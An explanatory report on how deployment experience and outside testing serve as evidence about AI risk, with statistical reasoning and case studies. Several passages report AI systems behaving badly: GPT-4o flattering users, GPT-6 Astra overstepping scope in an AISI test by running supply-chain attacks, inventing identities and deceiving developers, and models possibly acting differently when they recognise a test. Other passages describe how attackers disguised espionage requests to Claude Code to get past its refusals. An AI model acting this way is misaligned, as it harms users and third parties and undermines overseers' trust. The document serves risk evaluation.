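# Deployment experience and external research as evidence about an AI system's risks

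## The two kinds of evidence and the uncertainty they reduce

Deployment experience and external research are two sources of evidence about the harm an AI system causes or might cause. Deployment experience is what people learn from a system's actual use by the public, a limited group of customers or the developer's own staff. External research is the study of a system by people outside its developer, before or after release. Much of it is independent testing, in which outsiders run planned tests on the system, such as sending it several hundred dangerous requests and counting how many it fulfils.

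Developers can draw on both kinds of evidence when they decide whether to release a system and how widely. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) describe safe deployment as a gradual process in which the developer widens the model's contact with the outside world as evidence accumulates from tests and from early, small-scale use. This approach is usually called staged release. They also expect evaluation to continue after deployment, because users find unforeseen applications and prompting tricks, and because developers keep changing the model by training it further or connecting it to new tools.

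### Who studies the system, and who is using it

Who studies an AI system is a separate question from whether real users are using it during the study. Research is "external" if an outside team does it, whether before or after deployment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that testers can attack a model's safeguards at either stage.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes two examples of evidence gathered without users. For the launch of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI trained the models further, as an attacker might, to estimate how dangerous they could become in biology or hacking. It also gave early versions of GPT-5 to outside organisations. METR, a research nonprofit, measured how long a task the model could complete, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested its knowledge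 of virology.

Once a system has users, the developer has records of what those users encountered. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes that the developer forecast before release how often the model will misbehave, then check the forecast against these records. Outsiders can also study real use, though they often have to find their own data. For the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute took records of its own staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and re-ran the tasks in a test environment. This let the institute examine whether models can tell a test from real work.

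| | No real users yet | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| The developer studies the system | OpenAI's hostile training of gpt-oss | A developer's comparison of forecast misbehaviour with what its users meet |
| Outsiders study the system | METR's and SecureBio's tests of early versions of GPT-5 | The UK institute's study of its staff's work with Claude Code |

Deployment experience fills the right-hand column and external research the lower row, so they overlap in the lower right cell. The developer's own tests before release belong to neither and are the starting point that both must add to.

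Actual arrangements don't always fit the table, because one party can produce the evidence and another analyse it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that four outside organisations would study the company's systems from within. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of these assessments, six weeks of on-site work reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test whether a model deceives or manipulates. Apollo Research, another of the four, will examine the claim that models have not attempted to subvert their developer's intentions during internal use, according to the announcement as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Checking that claim means studying deployment experience, even though the only users are OpenAI's staff.

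The tests in the left-hand column are not perfectly contained either. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which model activity went beyond a test's intended boundaries. Such incidents can expose people to a system they never agreed to use.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

People who worry about "the risk" of a system may be unsure about quite different things.

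The easiest uncertainty to reduce is the rate of a known harm. A developer may know that its chatbot sometimes invents the dose of a medicine, but not whether this happens once in a hundred answers or once in a million. Estimating the harm rate, which is how often a given harm occurs per use, requires a count of the harms and the exposure, meaning the number of uses in which the harm could have occurred. Testers know the exposure because they chose it, but once the system is in use, somebody has to record it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about exposure and failures may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. The count of harms can also mislead, because it depends on the detection rate, the share of harms that somebody notices and attributes to the system.

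Severity is how bad the harm is when it happens. A dose invented by a chatbot does nothing if a pharmacist catches it but may kill the patient if nobody does. Tests mostly measure the chatbot's answer, which is the same in both cases. Expert judgment can close part of the gap between measuring answers and measuring harm. OpenAI, for example, asked biology specialists to try their own scenarios on a version of its model trained to refuse nothing, and to score how much it would help a novice. In medicine, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes extending monitoring after release to patients' health outcomes, but notes that each organisation's data may remain inaccessible to others.

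Tests do not measure harms that nobody has thought of, because testers have to decide what to look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the variety of possible uses makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every way a system could fail. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay in discussing unintended uses that emerge only after deployment. Experiments can also reveal surprises. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could make it significantly more capable. That discovery changed what an evaluator of the same model would need to test for.

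Some effects on society appear only when many people use a system. For example, a chatbot might change politics if fifty million people got all their news from it, but not if only one person did. Shevlane and colleagues leave such structural risks out of their framework, arguing that these risks depend heavily on social, political and economic forces outside the model and that model evaluation reveals less about them. A small trial also reveals less about these risks, because the number of users is part of the cause. Economists who model the problem call learning about harm "learning by doing" when it happens only through adoption and grows with it, and "lab learning" when it needs no adoption.

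Only the rate lends itself to simple arithmetic. It is worth going through, because the arithmetic shows how little a reassuring result can mean.

### How a result changes a belief

A result should change a belief to the extent that it would be more probable if the belief were true than if it were false. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the observation is if the system is harmful than if it is safe. The rule for using it is short when beliefs take the form of odds:

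odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, applies this to safety tests. Suppose that a harmful model answers 1% of dangerous requests and an acceptable one answers 0.5%. An evaluator sends 520 such requests, the size of a widely used public test set, and the model answers none. This is a clean result, meaning a test or period of use in which nobody observed a harm. A harmful model would produce it about 0.5% of the time and an acceptable one about 7.4% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is roughly 0.073. An evaluator who was 50% confident that the model was harmful should now be about 7% confident, and one who was 90% confident should still be about 40% confident.

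If the harm is ten times rarer, at 0.1% for the harmful model and 0.05% for the acceptable one, the same clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, and the evaluator who began at 50% moves only to about 44%. Both kinds of model would usually pass such a test, so passing it does little to distinguish them. A single harmful answer would have moved the evaluator further, to about 61%. At the earlier, higher rates, one harmful answer among 520 would instead favour the safer hypothesis, because the harmful model should have given about five.

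More requests would help, and so would a better test. Kaur imagines a campaign by skilled attackers that succeeds against 90% of harmful models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is harmful fall ninefold, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean requests in the rarer-harm example. If the attackers also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign would cut the odds by only a third. These success rates are illustrative. To measure real ones, an evaluator needs to run the attacks on reference models already known to be harmful or acceptable, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the results of such a check.

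The weight of a clean result also depends on whether the developer could have suppressed a bad one. If it could, readers would see clean reports about harmful and safe systems alike, and the likelihood ratio would move towards 1. The conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, guard against this by requiring that evaluators keep full editorial control and that no payment depend on what they find. OpenAI's published terms from 2025 meet the payment condition but give the company a right to review and approve publications, which it says it uses to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. Outsiders' work under such terms is still external research, but a reader should give a clean result somewhat less weight than if the evaluators had full editorial control.

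Severity matters again when someone has to act on the belief. If releasing a harmful model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, Kaur's rule allows release only once the odds of harm have fallen to 1 in 100. Starting from even odds, reaching that threshold takes 915 clean trials if the harmful model's rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

### The rule of three

Often nobody has two precise hypotheses to compare, and the practical question is how high the harm rate could still be after a clean result. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed this question for surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death or complication. It reminded them of the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is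 about 3/*n*, when *n* is above 30.

If each trial has a probability *p* of harm and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. So 3,000 clean trials support the claim that the probability of harm is below 1 in 1,000, while the 520 requests in the earlier example only support the claim that it is below 1 in 174.

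"With 95% confidence" here means that if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, a run of 3,000 clean trials would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which nobody can state without a prior belief about the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for including that prior belief explicitly in the calculation. Supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting answers when no event has occurred, and a cautious upper limit may lead to a worse decision when someone later relies on it.

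The rule also depends on assumptions that AI tests and real use may not meet, in different ways. Test writers often produce many variants of one request, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. With families of 25 variants and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur's rough correction makes 3,000 trials equivalent to about 880, which weakens the supported claim to something like "below 1 in 290". The trials must also resemble the uses to which the claim applies. Without some reason to think they do, a test that finds no harm places no limit on the harm rate in use.

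Real use removes much of that last difficulty but makes detection the weak point. If people notice and report only one harm in ten, 3,000 uses without a report support only a claim of "below 1 in 100". But use can supply far more trials than tests can. A claim of "below 1 in a million" requires about three million clean trials, and the largest of the eight public test sets in Kaur's comparison has 2,100 items. Claims that strong matter for a popular product because, at a million uses a day, a harm rate just under 1 in 1,000 still means almost a thousand harms daily.

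Deployment experience comes from people using the system, and they bear the harm if it turns out to be dangerous. Tests before release spare them most of that harm, but require time, money and access that the developer has to grant. To decide when and how widely to release a system, people need to know which uncertainties each source of evidence reduces, how much harm it risks and what resources it requires.

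## What use by real people reveals

Deployment experience can reveal harms that are too rare for testers to find. Suppose a system causes a serious harm once in every 10 million uses. Testers who run 10,000 trials have a 0.1% chance of seeing the harm, and a million trials would raise that chance to 9.5%. At 100 million uses a day, the harm occurs about ten times daily. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. If each of them sent two messages a week, the system would have received more than 100 million messages a day.

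Real use adds situations that nobody scripted, even if a developer has run a hundred million automated tests. One of the recalls the robotaxi company Waymo announced in November 2026 followed such a case. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), a car obeyed an officer directing traffic, something then temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed.

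Some users are trying to do harm, and they may put more time and money into it than a tester with a fixed budget. They also respond to what defenders do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer did. A test could reproduce this only if it included defenders as well as the attacker and ran long enough for each to react to the other.

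Ordinary users change their habits too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. Test questions that matched real use in 2024 would have included too few of these conversations. Shevlane and colleagues therefore want developers to write new tests based on what they see in early use.

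### What a quiet record means

Use by real people reveals a harm only if someone notices it and connects it to the system. If a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose and the family blames the pharmacy, the developer's records won't show the harm.

A clean record is stronger evidence of safety when people were more likely to notice a harm. Suppose an observer thinks a system has a 30% chance of being harmful, and a month of use passes without a report. If people would have noticed the harm 90% of the time, a harmful system had only a 10% chance of producing no reports, while a safe one was certain to produce none. The probability that the system is harmful then falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%. If people would have noticed only 20% of the time, it falls only to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.70), or about 26%, so the observer has learned almost nothing from the month.

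The 90% and 20% are chances of noticing at least one case during the month. The detection rate, which is the chance of noticing any given case, can be much lower. If a system causes ten cases a day, or 300 in a month, and the detection rate is 1%, people would notice three on average, and the chance of noticing at least one is 95%. With a detection rate of 0.1%, that chance is 26%.

A very large number of uses can make up for poor detection if each case has an independent chance of being detected. Often, though, the same gap hides every case, and more users will not help. This happens when a developer has no measure of flattery, or when victims of hacking never learn which tools the hackers used.

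Poor detection also makes reports hard to interpret. Forty reports could mean 80 cases at a detection rate of 50%, or 4,000 at a rate of 1%. A sudden rise in reports may mean that the system has become more harmful or that more people are looking. Comparing independent records of the same events is one way to tell which. If outsiders film 20 incidents and the company's logs contain 15 of them, the logs probably record about three-quarters of incidents of that kind.

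Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts to rate 27 safety measures. Depending on the kind of risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would reduce it, and 62% to 87% agreed that outside audits before release would. But the survey assumed that companies would carry out each measure well, under competent regulators. For reporting, this sets aside much of the difficulty, because somebody has to recognise an incident before it can be reported.

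### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning its responses were aimed at pleasing users even when this was bad for them. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

OpenAI had tested the update on questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety tests, mostly concerned with malicious users, and looked at the model's answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked with the model to form an impression of how it behaved. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users to compare their reactions with everyone else's.

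The model generally did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model.

The A/B test was deployment experience, drawn from real people's conversations, but its results were misleading. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. People often like flattery, so sycophancy could improve these results even though it was harmful. Users were at least as likely to respond well to a sycophantic model as to a good one, so their approval should not have reassured anyone that the model wasn't sycophantic. Worse, OpenAI had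 used the same thumbs ratings as a new training signal in the update, and it believes this helped cause the sycophancy.

After the full release, OpenAI spent two days watching early use and user feedback. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions given to the model with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had meanwhile complained in public. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that one of them pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. This was a small test of the kind an outside researcher might run, and it was possible because the model was public. OpenAI thanked the users who had spoken up, but it has not distinguished between what it learned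 from them and what it learned from its own monitoring.

Wide use exposed within days a fault that a trial with real users had missed. Testing before release could also have exposed it. The expert testers had partly noticed the problem, and OpenAI could have added tests for sycophancy to its launch process earlier, as it has since begun to do. The release made it certain that the fault mattered enough to test for, but did not show how much damage it had done. The company's two accounts do not say how many people acted on bad advice, and a thumbs-down button could not have measured that.

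### The espionage campaign that used Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group of hackers using Claude Code to break into organisations. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. The group aimed at roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

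Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, so the attackers disguised them. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked harmless one at a time. A safety test that sends single dangerous requests and counts refusals would miss this method. Testers could imitate it, and they have a reason to now that they know about it.

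Anthropic's detection systems eventually flagged the campaign because the activity was sustained. The company then spent ten days investigating its extent, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went. A shorter or slower campaign with the same disguise might well have gone unnoticed.

The episode also gave evidence about severity that is hard to get in a laboratory. It showed that a capable group could use the model's skills to carry out real intrusions. It also showed that Claude's unreliability held the attackers back. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims.

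Outsiders have had to take most of this on trust. mbgsec (2025), a security blog, objected that Anthropic had published no code, no network records and none of the technical traces that other defenders could use to recognise the same attackers. In its shorter summary, for example, Anthropic first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Only the company had the data to catch the mistake. Its admission that criminals and spies misuse its product is more believable because it is somewhat embarrassing, but Anthropic also used the episode to argue that defenders need models like Claude.

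Later disclosures have been easier to check. Anthropic's 2026 account of the suspected Russian group includes technical traces and a reference to a separate report on one of the group's methods, which Microsoft's security researchers had published that July. Anthropic also found that the way of working it had seen in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. This is useful evidence of how misuse is changing, but it doesn't give a rate of harm, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. Anthropic also banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but that number doesn't give a rate of harm either, because it covers only the misuse that the company found.

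### Waymo's cars and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety. Its software had long included a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the rule had caused no harm of this kind. A release dated 20 August, which most of the cars received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car as being in the bus's way and moved it. As with GPT-4o, the fault came from combining parts that had seemed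 acceptable on their own.

Waymo and the public learned separately that the company's cars were driving past stopped school buses. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when its fleet monitoring detected a car that had slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. Meanwhile, Michigan Public (2025) reported that an Atlanta television station had broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of that coverage. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one media report and no reports from the manufacturer.

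From that one video, NHTSA inferred that there had probably been other incidents. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week, so a passer-by was unlikely to have filmed the only case. The school district in Austin, Texas, soon confirmed this. The Atlanta incident prompted it to review footage from its bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing*. By 20 November, when it wrote the letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, including one in which a student was still in the road. The district presumably already had some of this evidence, and the detection rate rose because it reviewed the footage.

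| Who was watching | Source of the data | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Monitoring of its fleet | A first known event on 22 September and a rising rate by October 2025 |
| Police | Citations known to Waymo | 12 that Waymo linked to the fault, from 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| Austin's school district | Cameras on its buses | 19 violations by 20 November 2025 |

Waymo installed a correction in all its cars between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled the software in December. It knew of no collisions caused by the fault. Waymo had assured the Austin district in a letter of 5 November that the updates were in place, but the district counted five violations after that letter. Some of these may have involved cars that did not yet have the new software. But violations continued in January 2026, after all the cars had the correction, and the district's total reached 24 that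 month (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025 (Education Week, 2026), so their count begins before the August release that Waymo blames.

One of the January cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly and asked a remote human assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove on. Continued observation after the repair therefore revealed a second weakness that produced the same visible behavior.

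In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the known violations had come after the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is a quiet record of the kind discussed above, because a citation requires a working camera, someone to review the footage and police who act on it. Schools were also on holiday for part of that period. Eight months without citations is mildly good news, but it would be stronger evidence if Waymo also published how many stopped school buses its cars had encountered.

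### Harms that use reveals poorly

People discovered these three faults within weeks of the first known signs. Each produced something an observer could recognise at the time (an absurd compliment, a burst of hacking, a car moving past a stop arm), but other harms are much less visible.

Early use can miss harms that develop slowly. Users could tell in a day that GPT-4o was flattering them, but emotional dependence on a chatbot might take months to develop. OpenAI conceded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If a harm takes 60 days to appear, a system with 100 million uses a day has had nine billion uses after 90 days, but only the three billion from the first 30 days could have produced a visible case. The rule of three should therefore be applied to three billion uses, not nine billion.

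A system may also harm people who never use it, and they can't report the harm through its feedback buttons. The children in Austin, for example, were not Waymo's passengers. The district could document the danger because its buses already had cameras to catch drivers who fail to stop, but few other AI harms happen in front of equipment installed to record them. Some attackers also hide what they are doing from their victims. The suspected Russian group in Anthropic's 2026 account copied people's WhatsApp conversations with read receipts switched off so that the victims would not notice.

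Misuse may leave the developer with no useful trace. This is clearest with openly released weights, which people can run on their own computers, but it also happens with systems that the developer hosts. Anthropic can see what people do with Claude but not what the same people do with other companies' models, so an attacker who divides the work among several companies could show each one only a harmless part. Attackers can also use someone else's credentials. In another case from the 2026 account, criminals stole a company's API key, the code that gives its software access to an AI service, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

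In the same account, Anthropic reports finding no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and notes that their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. This finding is hard to interpret because the safeguards may have worked, attackers may have found the other models sufficient, or they may have disguised their work better. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many people tried to misuse Fable and Mythos, and how often Anthropic's systems catch attacks that its own staff stage on those models.

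The hardest harms to detect may be those that also happen without AI. Waymo can at least compare its cars with human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, and that the company said it believed the updated cars did better than human drivers. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. This comparison doesn't excuse a fault that a company knows how to fix, but it helps show whether replacing drivers with software makes the roads safer.

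A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has no such obvious comparison. Suppose that each week one person in 100,000 has a certain kind of personal crisis for reasons unrelated to AI. Among 500 million weekly users, that is about 5,000 crises. If the chatbot causes another 50, nobody will notice, because the weekly total typically varies by about 70 in either direction by chance. Over a year, the extra 2,600 cases would be too many to attribute to chance, but only someone who knew how many crises to expect without the chatbot could recognise them as extra. Individual stories don't show whether the chatbot was the cause either, since most people in crisis who had recently talked to it would have been in crisis anyway.

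A randomised trial can supply the missing comparison, because the people who keep the old version show what would have happened without the new one. This comparison group lasts only until the developer gives everyone the new version. OpenAI had such a group in its A/B test of GPT-4o, but to detect a harm like this one, it would have needed to make the trial much larger, run it for months and ask people how their lives were going.

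## What outside researchers reveal

Outside researchers can set up comparisons that ordinary use doesn't provide, for example by randomly assigning people to work with or without an AI system. They can also test a system in situations its users would rarely encounter. But until the system is public, they depend on the developer for access, and often for permission to publish.

### Forms of external research

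Some outsiders check the developer's work. They may rerun its tests, usually those with results that were surprising or close to a danger threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, replication often uncovers small but important problems, such as a score that changes when the prompts are slightly reworded. A faithful replication also copies any mistake in the test's design, so reviewers have to look for those separately. For example, they might ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology.

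OpenAI asked external researchers to review its hostile training of gpt-oss rather than replicate it, because few organisations outside the large laboratories could have run the experiments. The review took several weeks. OpenAI changed its training process in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations.

Reviewers can also examine the whole argument from evidence to conclusion. METR (2026) did this for the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. The conclusion could still be true, but readers had less reason to believe it than the report implied.

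Outside researchers run their own tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes giving the model objectives to reach against current off-the-shelf software and hardware, without planting any weakness for it to find. If a developer and an outsider reach the same conclusion by different methods, they are less likely to have made the same mistake.

In expert probing, specialists use the system however they choose and judge its output, as OpenAI's biologists did. Specialists in breaking safeguards work similarly, but act as attackers. By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report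 pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

Controlled trials measure what people achieve with a system's help, which indicates the risk of harm more directly than the quality of its answers does. Outside researchers can also study systems in public use, with or without the developer's cooperation.

### Searching for a rare harm

A tester who looks for a rare harm can learn far more from each trial than an observer of ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice half the time when someone asks in Welsh about combining two particular medicines, and one conversation in five million includes such a question. Dangerous advice of this kind then appears in 1 in 10 million conversations. A tester who suspects the problem and tries five such conversations has a 97% chance of seeing it. An observer of ordinary use would have to check every answer in about 35 million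 conversations to have the same chance.

The tester loses her advantage if she never thinks to try Welsh. She also can't learn from her five conversations how often real users ask the question, which she needs to know to estimate how much harm the chatbot will do. Usage records can provide that number, so the two kinds of evidence are more useful together.

Her search might also find nothing, and Kaur's formulas show how much that is worth. Kaur works for the research arm of APIsec, a security company, and such a company could profit from the conclusion that skilled attacks are better evidence than standard tests. But anyone can check the algebra. Let *h* be the rate at which a harmful model gives harmful answers and *a* the lower rate for an acceptable model. After *n* independent prompts without a harmful answer,

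likelihood ratio = ((1 − *h*) / (1 − *a*))ⁿ

Sometimes an evaluator only wants to know that a harmful model would probably have failed the test. Kaur's standard is that a harmful model should have less than a 5% chance of a clean result. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, 299 prompts are enough to meet this standard at a harm rate of 1%, and seven of the eight public test sets she compares have at least that many.

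For much rarer harms, the number of prompts becomes impractical. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as an upper limit on what an evaluator could run, and relaxes the standard so that a clean result need only halve the odds that the model is harmful. If an acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often as a harmful one, the test can meet this standard only when the harm rate is above

*h* ≈ ln 2 / (100,000 × ½) ≈ 1.4 in 100,000

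Under the 5% standard, the limit would be about 3 in 100,000. For harms rarer than this, Kaur thinks evaluators should stop asking for larger test sets and rely on other evidence. She doesn't claim that any particular weapons risk is that rare, because the rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

Her alternative is a search that separates harmful models from acceptable ones more sharply. The same formula applies, with *h* and *a* as the chances that a campaign of attacks succeeds against a harmful and an acceptable model. This is why, with her illustrative success rates of 90% and 10%, a failed campaign provided as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts.

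The comparison counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt is based on the last answer. For a second trial, someone, preferably a different person, would have to start again from the beginning.

AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested. If experts always succeed, their success does not show which systems are better protected, but the number of hours they needed can.

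A search that finds a harmful output is easier to interpret than one that doesn't. If other researchers can reproduce the output, it is nearly conclusive evidence that the system can produce it. When thousands of prompts fail to produce the output, that is only very weak evidence that a method nobody has tried would fail too.

### Attacks on simulated networks

In April 2026 AISI tested whether an AI model could take over a company's network without human help. It had built a simulated network in which a full takeover required 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the simulation. It completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

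The model's three successes in ten attempts showed that it could attack the network, but they are compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. There were no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

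The same model failed on a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding much from this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial equipment. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview later solved the simulation in three of ten attempts. It is generally risky to conclude that a model lacks an ability because a tester failed to bring it out.

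AISI has since built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger access controls, automated protection on its computers and no planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under those conditions is above 78%.

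This result partly answers the objection that the first network was too easy, but again nobody was watching the network, Zero Energy, or responding to the attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other conditions that favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards and turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect. However, an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. He also cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI kept the internet off throughout, and had earlier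 published a report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of its own cyber tests.

### Attacks outside the permitted scope

The network tests measured what models can do when an evaluator tells them to attack. On 28 September 2026 AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets without permission. Before OpenAI released the model, AISI gave it a security task in a simulated environment and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the intended target depends on.

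GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source software.

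Ambiguity in the instructions makes this somewhat less damning. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets, so ambiguity cannot fully explain its behaviour.

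The test showed that Astra would do this in AISI's simulation, and more often than its predecessors. It did not measure how often the public product would cause harm. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing in a real environment, but has no figure for how often.

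In its safety overview, OpenAI claims that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. It reports a large simulation based on its internal use of Codex, its programming assistant. AISI found the opposite. Both findings can be correct, because Astra could overstep less often than Sol in everyday programming but more often when asked to carry out a security test. AISI used information from earlier incidents to decide where to look, and it acknowledged that this method may miss failures that have not occurred in previous models.

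### A laboratory trial with novices

Tests of computer attacks can run almost entirely in software, but testing whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology requires putting them in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with mid-2025 AI models or with the internet alone on a series of laboratory tasks modelled on producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

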